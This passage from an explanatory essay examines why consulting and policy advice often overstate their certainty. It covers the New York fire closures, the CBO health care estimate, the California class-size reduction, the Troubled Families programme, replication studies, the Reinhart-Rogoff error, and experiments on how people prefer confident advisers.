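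A client cannot see how it would have done without consultants. It could compare itself with similar companies, but individual companies vary too much for the comparison to show whether consulting helped. The standard error in the Belgian study suggests that changes in productivity had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points across companies. With that much variation, more than 40% of clients would have fallen behind comparable companies even if consulting had raised every client's productivity by exactly 3.6%. If consulting had no effect, about half would still have pulled ahead, and many of them would probably have credited their consultants.

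Timing makes it harder to tell whether consultants helped. The estimated gains in Belgium grew over several years, but fewer than 40% of the clients were still buying consulting a year after the event. By the time any benefit was visible, most of the consultants had left, and the clients had probably changed in many other ways.

Many clients don't set a measure of success. When Bijnens and colleagues asked consultants which performance measures their contracts usually contained, 26% said there were typically none. The most common measure was cost reduction, which 39% chose. But a fall in costs doesn't show that the consultants caused it, because the client might have made the same cuts without help.

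Of the Mexican control firms that had never used consultants, 22% said one reason was that they didn't know the benefits. Kellogg Insight reports that Dean Karlan, one of the researchers, wondered why the consultants' own businesses weren't growing rapidly if they were so good at helping others grow. One possible answer is that clients can't tell good consultants from bad ones, so the good ones struggle to win more work or charge more for it.

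## How has confident policy advice gone wrong?

Governments have bought analysis from outside advisers since the Second World War. The best-known supplier is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of operations research for the US Air Force. According to City Limits' *A City on Fire*, Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford in 1961 to become secretary of defense and hired RAND analysts. Their method, systems analysis, modelled a whole operation mathematically and compared the costs of different ways to reach a goal. By the late 1960s, RAND was offering its services to cities.

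Programme evaluation measures the actual effects of a policy, which models try to predict in advance. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whose work shaped the field, argued that researchers should judge a study first by whether its findings are credible for the people in it, and only then by whether they apply elsewhere, which is called external validity. Researchers later ran large randomised trials of welfare reforms, and a 2002 US law on education research favoured random assignment wherever feasible. From 2010, some governments set up "nudge units" to test small changes to letters and forms. This approach is now known as evidence-based policy.

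Manski argues that policy analysts often express more certainty than their evidence can support, and he identifies six practices by which they do so. The table lists these practices, as Manski later defined them, with the cases that best fit each.

| Practice | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | The official budget estimate for the 2010 US health care law |
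| Dueling certitudes | Analysts start from different assumptions and make contradictory predictions | A rival estimate for the same law; two studies of cocaine policy |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst chooses assumptions that lead to a predetermined conclusion | Milton Friedman on school vouchers |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst uses untenable assumptions to apply findings elsewhere | New York's fire stations; California's class sizes |
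| Illogical certitude | An analyst draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | England's Troubled Families Programme |
| Media overreach | Journalists or publicists report an analysis too early or exaggerate it | Popular accounts of the New York fires |

Illogical certitude also covers mistakes in calculation, such as the spreadsheet error in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's study of public debt. Conflating science and advocacy is the hardest practice to prove, because it depends on what the analyst intended. In 1955 the economist Milton Friedman argued for school vouchers without citing any evidence about their effects. He replied to objections that it was "not at all clear" they were right, which Manski sees as shifting the burden of proof. But Friedman may have found his own theory convincing.

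### New York's fire stations

In 1968, New York's fire department was struggling to keep up with alarms, which had risen from 116,000 to 227,000 a year in five years while its resources had hardly changed. Some fire companies, each with one engine or ladder truck, were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year. Mayor John Lindsay brought in RAND to help the department and other city agencies. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the work that followed, but Kolesar was on the RAND team, so he is not a neutral source.

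Experiments with the number of fire companies on duty would have been expensive or dangerous, so the team used models. The most influential idea was a square root law, under which the average distance to a fire is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of available companies per unit of area. If an area has 16 companies and all are free, closing one increases the average distance by about 3%, because the square root of 16/15 is about 1.03. If eight are usually out at other fires, the same closure leaves seven free companies instead of eight, and the distance increases by about 7%.

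When the city needed to save money, the department used these models to look for the closures that would do the least harm. It closed six companies and moved seven others in 1972. By 1978 it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and some neighbourhoods sued, but the city won, partly because its decisions seemed to be based on strong analysis.

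The best-known critics of the closures are Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who have campaigned against them since the 1970s. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), they say that RAND and the department told local politicians the cuts would not significantly increase response times, and that this assurance came entirely from the model. RAND had timed about 2,000 responses, but by only 15 units. None were engines, and 11 were in Lower Manhattan. This may not have mattered much, since Green and Kolesar report that the travel-time model later held up in other cities.

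The Wallaces have a stronger objection to how the department used the results. The department divided the city into types of area and took fire companies from places where response times were better than average for their type. Many of these places were poor and crowded, and they had more companies because they had more fires.

Response time was also only a proxy, like cholesterol in a trial of a heart drug. Residents needed to know whether more homes would burn and more people would die. In a memo from 1972 or 1973, Ed Ignall of the RAND team proposed comparing property damage with the distance fire companies had travelled, and listed reasons this would be difficult. He seems to have been trying to fix the problem, although the Wallaces see the memo as proof that the team knew its work was unethical. The closures went ahead without an answer, so it is fairly safe to call this wishful extrapolation.

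It is much less certain that the closures burned down the Bronx. Alarms had already nearly doubled before the first closures, so the closures can't have started the crisis. Deaths don't show a clear effect either. They peaked at 310 in 1970 and were at 289 in 1976, according to Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of a book that blames the closures. Wolfe knew the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and defends him throughout, but takes the 1970 figure from the department's annual reports and the 1976 figure from the journal Management Science.

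Wolfe also points out that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, but that count starts seven years before the first cuts, so it doesn't isolate their effect. According to the Wallaces, the unions had forced the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods in 1968 to relieve the busiest crews. The later cuts removed some of that relief while the fires continued.

How much blame the models deserve also depends on what the city would have done without them. By 1974 it was in a severe budget crisis and the mayor's office was asking for closures. The city would probably have closed some companies anyway, perhaps in the neighbourhoods with the least political influence, which were often the ones that did lose companies. The Wallaces call one of the models the "sole basis" for the 1972 cuts, while Wolfe says RAND was not in the room when the department decided.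 RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the changes as "based partially" on its analysis. Green and Kolesar call the models influential, but say other considerations, "some overtly political", also mattered.

There is better evidence for a different cause, the FAIR plans that many states introduced from 1968 to insure property that private companies had refused to cover. The plans often paid more than a building in a declining neighbourhood was worth, so a landlord could gain from a fire. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) looked at 26 large cities and compared neighbourhoods that private insurers had been leaving with others in the same city, before and after 1968. The gap in housing losses grew more in states that adopted the plans early. The affected neighbourhoods lost an additional 313 pre-war homes per census tract,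 about 30% of the 1950 average.

This result holds when they leave out any one city, so New York's fire station closures cannot explain it. Their evidence on fires is weaker because the estimate is imprecise. Cities in the early states had 32% more building fires after 1968 than expected, but the standard error implies a range from about 4% to 68%. For New York, the central estimate amounts to about 13,000 extra fires in 1978. The main analysis doesn't test the effect of station closures, which could have let fires spread further regardless of what started them.

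Popular accounts have expressed much more certainty. Penguin Random House advertised Joe Flood's book *The Fires* with the claim that fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeated Flood's statement that one neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe checked the census and found the tract had 836 housing units in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

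The case against landlords can be overstated too. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* quotes the historian Bench Ansfield calling the evidence that they were responsible "unequivocal". But according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, Ansfield counts 13,752 verified arsons in buildings in 1976, about a quarter of the 56,810 building fires the department recorded that year. Landlords' true share could be much larger, because many arsons go undetected and neglect by landlords also causes fires. The insurance plans probably contributed to the destruction, and the closures probably made some fires worse, but nobody has convincingly measured how much damage the closures did.

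### The $138 billion estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government. In March 2010 its director, Douglas Elmendorf, wrote to the Speaker of the House estimating that the health care legislation now known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. Manski points out that the 25-page letter gave no range for this figure and did not document how the CBO had reached it.

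The legislation changed many rules at once, and its cost depended on how patients, employers and doctors would respond. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that estimates of tax changes were often so uncertain that an analyst could honestly report half or twice the published number. Yet the New York Times reported the $138 billion figure without question, which is why Manski calls it a conventional certitude.

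For the following decade, Elmendorf gave only a "broad range" of savings, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP, and said a detailed projection would not be meaningful. But doctors and patients could change their behaviour soon after the law passed, so it made little sense to express uncertainty only from the eleventh year. Manski is confident that Elmendorf knew the first figure was rough and gave it because Congress expected a single number.

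Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, disputed the estimate. He removed what he called "gimmicks and budgetary games" and concluded that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. The two estimates were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Holtz-Eakin didn't accuse the CBO of an arithmetic error. Each figure could follow correctly from its own assumptions, so a reader who saw only the totals couldn't choose between them.

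Two 1990s studies of cocaine policy led to a similar dispute. RAND estimated that cutting US cocaine use by 1% would cost $783 million through controls in the countries that produced the drug, compared with $34 million through treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of stopping drugs near their source at a few tens of millions of dollars. Officials and politicians cited whichever study supported their side. A National Research Council committee, chaired by Manski, found neither study a persuasive basis for policy. RAND's conclusions could reverse under other plausible assumptions, and the institute had assumed that enforcement caused every departure of cocaine prices from a steady decline.

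Later reviews of the CBO's health care forecasts are mixed. In *The CBO's Crystal Ball*, Glied, Arora and Solís-Román (2015) compared the CBO's forecasts for 2014 with what happened. The CBO overestimated enrolment in the new insurance marketplaces by 30% and their costs by 28%, and underestimated enrolment in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, by about 14%. It still did better than many other prominent forecasters. The comparison suggests that the CBO's analysts were competent and had good reason to publish a range.

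Nobody can directly check whether the Affordable Care Act reduced deficits by $138 billion, because nobody can observe the federal budget without it. *Budgetary and Economic Effects of Repealing the Affordable Care Act* (CBO, 2015) estimated that repeal would increase deficits by $353 billion over ten years, or by $137 billion after allowing for effects on the wider economy. The CBO also said the estimate was so uncertain that repeal might reduce deficits instead. The 2015 estimate covers different years, so it can't confirm the original one, but it is a much more honest description of what the CBO knew.

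A single official figure lets Congress debate a bill without first arguing over whose forecast to use, and Manski considers the argument that a shared number helps people coordinate. But publishing low and high estimates, as he proposes, would still let Congress use an agreed figure between them.

### Smaller classes in California

Advice can go wrong even when it is based on a good experiment. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR trial randomly assigned about 11,600 young pupils and their teachers to classes of different sizes in 79 schools. Pupils in classes of 13–17 scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those in classes of 22–25. The trial provided unusually strong evidence that smaller classes helped in the participating schools.

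In 1996, California began paying schools to cut class sizes in the first years of primary school from about 30 pupils to no more than 20. Supporters cited the results of STAR, an experiment in Tennessee. However, the small classes in STAR were smaller than those California was planning, and the experiment had not tested what would happen if nearly every school in a large state tried to hire teachers at once.

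California soon ran short of qualified teachers. In *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California*, Bohrnstedt and Stecher (2002) reported that the share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from under 2% to over 12% in about two years. The shortage was worst in schools with many poor pupils. Test scores rose, but they also rose for pupils who weren't in smaller classes, and the evaluators could not tell how much of the improvement was due to class size.

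Manski describes the same problem with vaccines. A trial that vaccinates a small share of a population can show whether the vaccine protects those people, but not how much disease there would be if most people were vaccinated. In Tennessee, a school could add a small class without much effect on the supply of teachers, whereas the statewide policy changed who was teaching.

*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) later separated the two effects as far as the data allowed. Smaller classes raised mathematics and reading scores when teachers' experience and qualifications were held constant, but the arrival of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset some or all of that gain in some schools. The Tennessee result therefore seems to have been right about small classes but a poor guide to the policy as a whole. This diagnosis is fairly convincing but not certain,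 because California introduced the policy so quickly and widely that it left few good comparison groups, which makes it hard to prove whether the programme worked.

### England's Troubled Families Programme

After riots in several English cities in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to "turn around" the lives of 120,000 troubled families. The government allocated £448 million to a programme that gave families a key worker to help with problems such as truancy, crime and unemployment. It paid councils up to £4,000 per family, but withheld part of the money until the family had met a target for school attendance and lower offending, or an adult had moved from benefits into steady work.

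In 2015 the government announced that councils had turned around 116,654 of 117,910 families, a success rate of 99%. Almost no social programme does that well. The figure was the number of families that had met a target, but the government presented it as the number the programme had helped. Supporting that claim would require an estimate of how many families would have met a target without the programme.

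The number could have been large, because families often entered the programme when things were going especially badly, and some would have improved without it. This is the same regression to the mean that affected the business success books. If, for example, 60% of such families would have met a target within the period anyway, a programme with no effect could report 60,000 successes for every 100,000 families. Payment by results made the problem worse, because councils earned money by finding families that met the targets and nothing by reporting those that didn't.

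The government had also commissioned a national evaluation, which compared participating families with similar families that had not yet taken part. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) found no consistent evidence that the programme had a significant or systematic impact on employment, benefits, school attendance, offending or child welfare. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the government had overstated the programme's success.

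Some critics then declared that the programme had failed, which also goes too far. Manski calls it illogical certitude to treat a lack of evidence for an effect as proof that there is none. The evaluators had incomplete data from councils and could follow families for only about a year, which may be too short. An evaluation of the programme's next phase, published by the housing ministry in 2019, found that 1.7% of children in participating families were in care about two years later, compared with 2.5% in a matched group. Councils hadn't chosen families at random, and the programme had changed by then, so this doesn't show that the original claim was right. We can be very sure that the 99% figure didn't measure the programme's effect, but we are much less sure what that effect was.

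### How often do promising policies disappoint?

These cases are all famous because something went wrong or people fought over them. Studying only famous failures is the reverse of studying only great companies, and it can't show how common overconfident advice is. Two reviews give a better idea of how much an adviser should usually promise.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two groups of randomised trials of nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In the first group, published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The second group came from the records of two large US nudge units and covered 126 trials and 23 million people. The average increase in that group was 1.4 points. An adviser who relied on the journals would tell a city that sending letters to 100,000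 residents would persuade 8,700 more of them to act, when 1,400 would have been a better guess.

The journals gave a misleading picture mainly because striking results were more likely to be published. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that this selection, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the journals' results and the nudge units'. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics sometimes tested more intensive changes than government departments did. The nudge units' trials still showed a real benefit, and a reminder that costs almost nothing can be worthwhile even if its effect is only 1.4 percentage points.

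Education trials also give reason for caution. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials commissioned by two major funders in England and the United States, with more than 1.2 million pupils in total. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of the gain in Tennessee, and the confidence intervals were on average 0.30 wide. A trial that found the average effect would therefore typically have an interval from about −0.09 to +0.21, which includes both modest harm and a benefit as large as Tennessee's.

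These trials are a useful starting point because many of the programmes had looked promising enough for a funder to pay for a large test. An adviser who expects a new teaching programme to produce a big improvement needs a specific reason to think it will do better than these did. The two reviews don't show how often advisers overclaimed, because they measured the effects of policies, not what anyone had promised beforehand.

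Evidence-based policy's own methods exposed many of these errors. The nudge units recorded their disappointing trials as well as their successes, education funders published unfavourable results for programmes they had funded, and the English government paid for the evaluation that undermined its own announcement. This is a reason to run more trials, especially before a policy expands. But the Troubled Families evaluation appeared more than a year after ministers had announced success. Trials also couldn't have settled everything. No city could safely close fire stations at random during a wave of fires, and Congress can't pass a health care law in half the country and compare the federal deficits.

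## How reliable is the research that advisers draw on?

Few advisers can run a trial for every client, so most rely on published research. A published finding can fail any of four tests. The table applies them to the retail chain whose coached managers hit their targets 20 points more often than the others.

| Test | What a checker does | In the coaching example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeats the same analysis on the same data | Rerun the chain's own calculation |
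| Robustness | Tries another reasonable analysis of the same data | Adjust for store size, or count sales instead of targets hit |
| Replicability | Repeats the study with new data | Collect figures from a similar chain |
| External validity | Looks for the same effect in a different setting | Collect figures from another country or decade |

### Getting the same numbers from the same data

For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 700 volunteers to try to reproduce the results of nearly 500 articles in Management Science, a leading business journal. Since 2019 the journal has required authors to provide their data and code, with exceptions for confidential or licensed data. When the volunteers had the data and the right software, they fully or largely reproduced the results of more than 95% of the articles under this policy. But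 they couldn't get some or all of the data for 29% of the articles, and the share fully or largely reproduced was 68% when all articles were counted.

Before the policy, only 12% of authors had volunteered their materials, and the checkers could reproduce 55% of those articles, or about 7% of all articles from the earlier period. The authors who shared nothing may have reported their results correctly, but readers could not verify this.

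Much of the missing data describes real companies. Laboratory experiments and simulations were easier to reproduce than field experiments and surveys, mainly because their data were available. For advisers, this means the evidence closest to a client's situation is often the hardest to check, as with McKinsey's unreleased diversity data.

Strategy research has a similar problem. Many common analyses can be rerun without the raw data, using the averages, standard deviations and correlations that articles often print. In *Is there a credibility crisis in strategic management research?*, Bergh, Sharp and colleagues (2017) tried this on 88 articles from the Strategic Management Journal, but 62 gave too little information to retest. About 30% of the studies they could retest had at least one hypothesis that lost its statistical support.

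In the studies that used ordinary regression, 14 results for hypotheses changed from significant to non-significant, and only three changed the other way. This imbalance could mean that authors slant their results toward significance, but random mistakes would produce a similar imbalance if most of the published results were significant to begin with. Eight of the 14 also came from a single article.

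The broadest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers from 2009–2018. Only 24% of the papers had available data, and for business papers they could find usable data for only about one in seven. Of the 143 papers they could test, about 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. By mid-2025, 52% of the journals in the study required data sharing, up from 27% in 2018.

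A result can be reproducible and still wrong, because faulty code gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and Cook reproduced more than 85% of results from 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals, but found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers.

How often results can be reproduced also depends on which data the checkers start with. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Teams that started with the authors' final data set fully reproduced 58% of the articles. From the raw data they fully reproduced only 28%, because they also had to repeat decisions about whom to exclude and how to build each measure.

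### Trying another reasonable analysis

Two competent analysts can get different answers from the same data by making different choices. In another SCORE study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently test each claim on the original data.

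Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts agreed much less about the size of the effect. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026, *Same Data, Divergent Results*). An adviser can therefore put more trust in the direction of a typical finding than in its size, but a client deciding how much to spend needs to know the size.

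The original researchers could also have tried several analyses and published the most striking one. Goldfarb and King, two management researchers, warn that trying just four shapes for a relationship, such as a straight line or a curve, can raise the chance of a false positive from one in 20 to about one in six. Honest researchers can do this without noticing if they stop trying analyses once a result makes sense to them.

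### Repeating the study with new data

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 164 papers. For 49% of the papers, the replications found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the published size, so small samples can't explain many of the failures.

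In business research, 17 of 36 papers (47%) replicated. With so few papers, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 65%. The median correlation fell from 0.24 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and a correlation of 0.10 for only 1%.

Some regression to the mean was inevitable, because the team chose only positive results to replicate. The business replications also mostly collected new data instead of using existing records, so the 47% may be a poor guide to research on company accounts.

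Many of the effects tested in SCORE probably exist but are much smaller than published, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all findings are false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE results and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Combining each pair, with corrections for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect in 59–81% of cases, depending on the method. But the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the original studies.

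Goldfarb and King (2016), in *Scientific apophenia in strategic management research*, reached a similar view of strategy research without repeating any studies. They estimated from the pattern of results in 300 papers that 24–40% of statistically significant results would lose significance if researchers ran the studies again. Their best guess was that about half of those results reflect effects very close to zero, and that the rest point in the right direction but are too large. These estimates depend on a statistical model, so the replications deserve more weight.

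Experiments on operations, such as how people order stock under uncertain demand, have done somewhat better. For *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023), Davis, Flicker and colleagues repeated ten prominent experiments, each at two sites. According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, six replicated at both sites, two at one site and two at neither. Fišar and colleagues give the success rate as 80%, counting the two that replicated at only one site. Researchers in the field had voted for the papers they wanted repeated, so even the 60% that replicated at both sites may not represent ordinary operations research.

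### Looking in other periods and places

Clients usually want to know about a different company and year from the ones a study covered. *Examining the generalizability of research findings from archival data* (Delios, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) tested 29 strategy findings, all from one large data set on Japanese companies' foreign investments. Each original study had used only some of the years or countries, which left the rest for new tests.

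The team repeated the original analyses on the original data and got matching results for 45% of them. The findings held in 55% of tests in other periods and 40% of tests in other places. For findings that had reproduced, those rates were 84% and 57%. There were only ten tests in other places, so the 57% must be four out of seven.

This is encouraging for advisers who use older research, since a finding that passes the most basic check often seems to hold in other years. But the new tests used the same kind of companies and the same measures, so they can't show whether a lesson about Japanese manufacturers abroad applies to an American hospital chain. A failure in a new place also doesn't prove the original finding wrong, since a strategy could work in one market and not in another. Delios and colleagues also asked 238 scientists to forecast some of the results, and the scientists could tell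 which findings were more likely to hold up in other periods. An adviser might get useful warnings by asking a few independent experts.

### A result can pass all four tests and still be causally wrong

None of these rates measures how often a causal claim is true. Suppose that in every retail chain, only managers of well-staffed shops sign up for coaching. Their shops would outsell the others in the original data, in new data and in other countries, even if coaching did nothing. A reanalysis would expose the mistake of crediting coaching only if someone had recorded staffing.

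A replication can repeat the original study's error. Repeating Gordon and colleagues' comparisons of Facebook users would probably produce the same inflated estimates, because Facebook would still choose who sees each ad in the same way. Tyner and colleagues note that their own successful replications could have this problem too, since an original study and its replication can share a confounder or a faulty measure.

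For causal advice, how a study accounted for what would have happened without the intervention matters more than whether the study has been replicated. A single well-run trial can be better evidence than ten surveys that agree with each other. An adviser still needs to know about replication too, because a small randomised experiment with a surprising result may be a fluke.

### The 90% debt threshold

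In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth at different levels of public debt in 20 advanced economies since 1946. They reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, in years when debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut spending soon cited the result. A budget plan from Paul Ryan, chair of the US House budget committee, called it "conclusive empirical evidence" that such debt significantly harms growth. Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, cited the 90% threshold in a letter to finance ministers.

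Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the averages, so Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. Herndon and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published their findings in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013).

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth as published | Average growth as recalculated |
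|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

Reinhart and Rogoff's most famous mistake was a spreadsheet formula that left out five of the 20 countries, but it accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Their data also lacked some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country in a category equal weight, regardless of how many years it spent there.

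The last two problems compounded each other in New Zealand. Four of its five high-debt years were missing, which left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That one year counted as much as 19 years in Britain, where growth averaged 2.4%. Only seven countries were left in the group, so New Zealand made up a seventh of the average. Its growth averaged 2.6% across all five years, and using them all would have raised the published figure by about 1.5 percentage points.

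Leaving out countries by accident is an error, but the choice of weighting is a matter of judgement. Herndon and his professors gave every year equal weight, which lets a few countries with long spells of high debt dominate the average, even though Britain's 19 consecutive years of high debt, for example, are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Reinhart and Rogoff could reasonably defend weighting by country, but a result that depended so heavily on one year in New Zealand was too fragile to guide national budgets.

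Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error. They denied leaving out data selectively, and said they had not yet checked the early New Zealand figures when they wrote the paper. They also pointed out, correctly, that the recalculated figures still show slower growth at high debt, and that their later study covering two centuries had put the gap at 1.2 percentage points. But the sudden drop at 90% disappeared in the recalculated data, where growth averaged 2.4% when debt was between 90% and 120% of GDP.

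Even the corrected figures don't show that debt slows growth. A recession cuts tax revenue and shrinks GDP, and both raise debt as a share of GDP. Using Herndon's data, the economist Arindrajit Dube found that high debt was more closely associated with slow growth in the preceding years than in the following ones. This suggests that much of the relationship comes from slow growth raising debt, though debt could still slow growth somewhat. Reinhart and Rogoff said that causation runs in both directions.

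The paper's effect on policy is unclear. Many of the politicians who cited it already favoured cuts, and Greece had little choice once it lost lenders' trust. The paper probably made austerity easier to defend, but nobody has shown that any government would have acted differently without it.

### How certainty grows on the way to the client

Ryan's "conclusive" evidence was a set of averages in a short paper. People often state findings with more certainty as they retell them, and the overstatement can begin in the research article itself. *On making causal claims* (Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 110 articles on leadership from top journals. The articles failed to address between 66% and 90% of the problems that can make a causal claim invalid, such as leaving out a common cause. Haber and colleagues (2018) examined the 50 health studies shared most on social media. They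 judged that 34% of the studies, and 48% of the news stories about them, used stronger causal language than the study designs justified.

Research is often publicised through press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper, and 40% gave more direct advice. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories also exaggerated it, compared with 18% when the release did not. The University of Bristol's press release about consultants in the NHS fits this pattern.

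Sumner's comparison is itself a correlation, and exciting studies might tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. In a later randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues edited the wording of some of 312 press releases to match the evidence. This made news headlines only slightly more accurate, at 56% compared with 52%, partly because press offices didn't always keep the edits. The careful releases received as much coverage as the others, so exaggeration may not gain universities any extra coverage.

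An adviser can mislead a client by choosing which studies to quote, even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose ten equally good trials test a coaching programme that really raises success by 5 points, and each has a standard error of 10 points. The best of the ten results will be a gain of about 20 points, on average. A consultant who cites only that trial reports its result accurately but makes the benefit look about four times as large as it is.

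Researchers often cite findings that failed to replicate without mentioning the failure. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose findings large replication projects had tested. The papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. Even after the failures became public, only 12% of new citations mentioned them. A client who checks an adviser's footnotes may find many respectable papers that repeat a finding without saying it failed to replicate.

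### Fabricated data

The problems described so far can occur without anyone lying. Fabrication seems to be much rarer, though surveys can only measure what people admit. In a 2009 review of surveys on research misconduct, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. Management research has had serious cases. By February 2017, journals had retracted 16 articles by the innovation researcher Ulrich Lichtenthaler, according to *Tests for Identifying “Red Flags” in Empirical Findings* (Bergh, Sharp and Li, 2017).

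One fabricated result also reached policymakers. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that customers of a car insurer were more honest about their mileage if they signed the form at the top instead of the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms. In 2020 the same researchers failed to replicate the effect, which showed that it was unreliable but not that the data were fabricated. They also published the original insurance data, which allowed the blog Data Colada to show the fabrication a year later. In the data, about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, which doesn't happen with real drivers. The journal retracted the paper.

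## What do people reward in an adviser?

A client who cannot check the research behind advice has to judge the adviser instead. Psychologists have studied how people do this with simple questions, such as whether a share price will rise or how much a stranger weighs. People tend to trust advisers who seem confident, but they often don't mind hearing that an outcome is uncertain. They are also swayed by advisers who agree with them, and their satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether the advice helped.

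### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the term "confidence heuristic" for the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had each judged how likely several shares were to rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three.

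Suppose two advisers both predict that ten shares will rise, and seven do. One gave each share a 70% chance of rising and the other gave each 95%. A client who only counts correct calls will see no difference between them. To notice that the second adviser was overconfident, the client has to compare the stated 95% with the 70% of shares that rose. Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence even affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

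Trusting a confident adviser is often sensible, because people usually sound surer about things they know well. It becomes risky when advisers can gain by sounding surer than they are and face no immediate penalty for it.

Clever clients may not be much safer from overconfident advice. In one of Price and Stone's experiments, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. But Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. That difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Enjoying hard thinking and being reflective are different traits, so both results can be true, but they make it hard to say which clients would recognize an overconfident adviser.

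### Selling advice in a market

In Price and Stone's experiments the advisers were fictional, so they could not react to what the students liked. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had real volunteers sell advice. New Scientist described an early version in 2009, in an article that Crossing Wall Street reprinted as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Some volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and earned cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

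The advisers sold estimates of a person's weight, stated as probabilities. In an example from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, an adviser might put a 70% chance on 170–179 pounds and divide the rest among other ranges. Before choosing, buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect.

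Radzevick and Moore also paired each adviser with a single customer, who could only decide whether to buy. The advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell. But their answers did not become steadily more precise, and competition made overconfidence worse.

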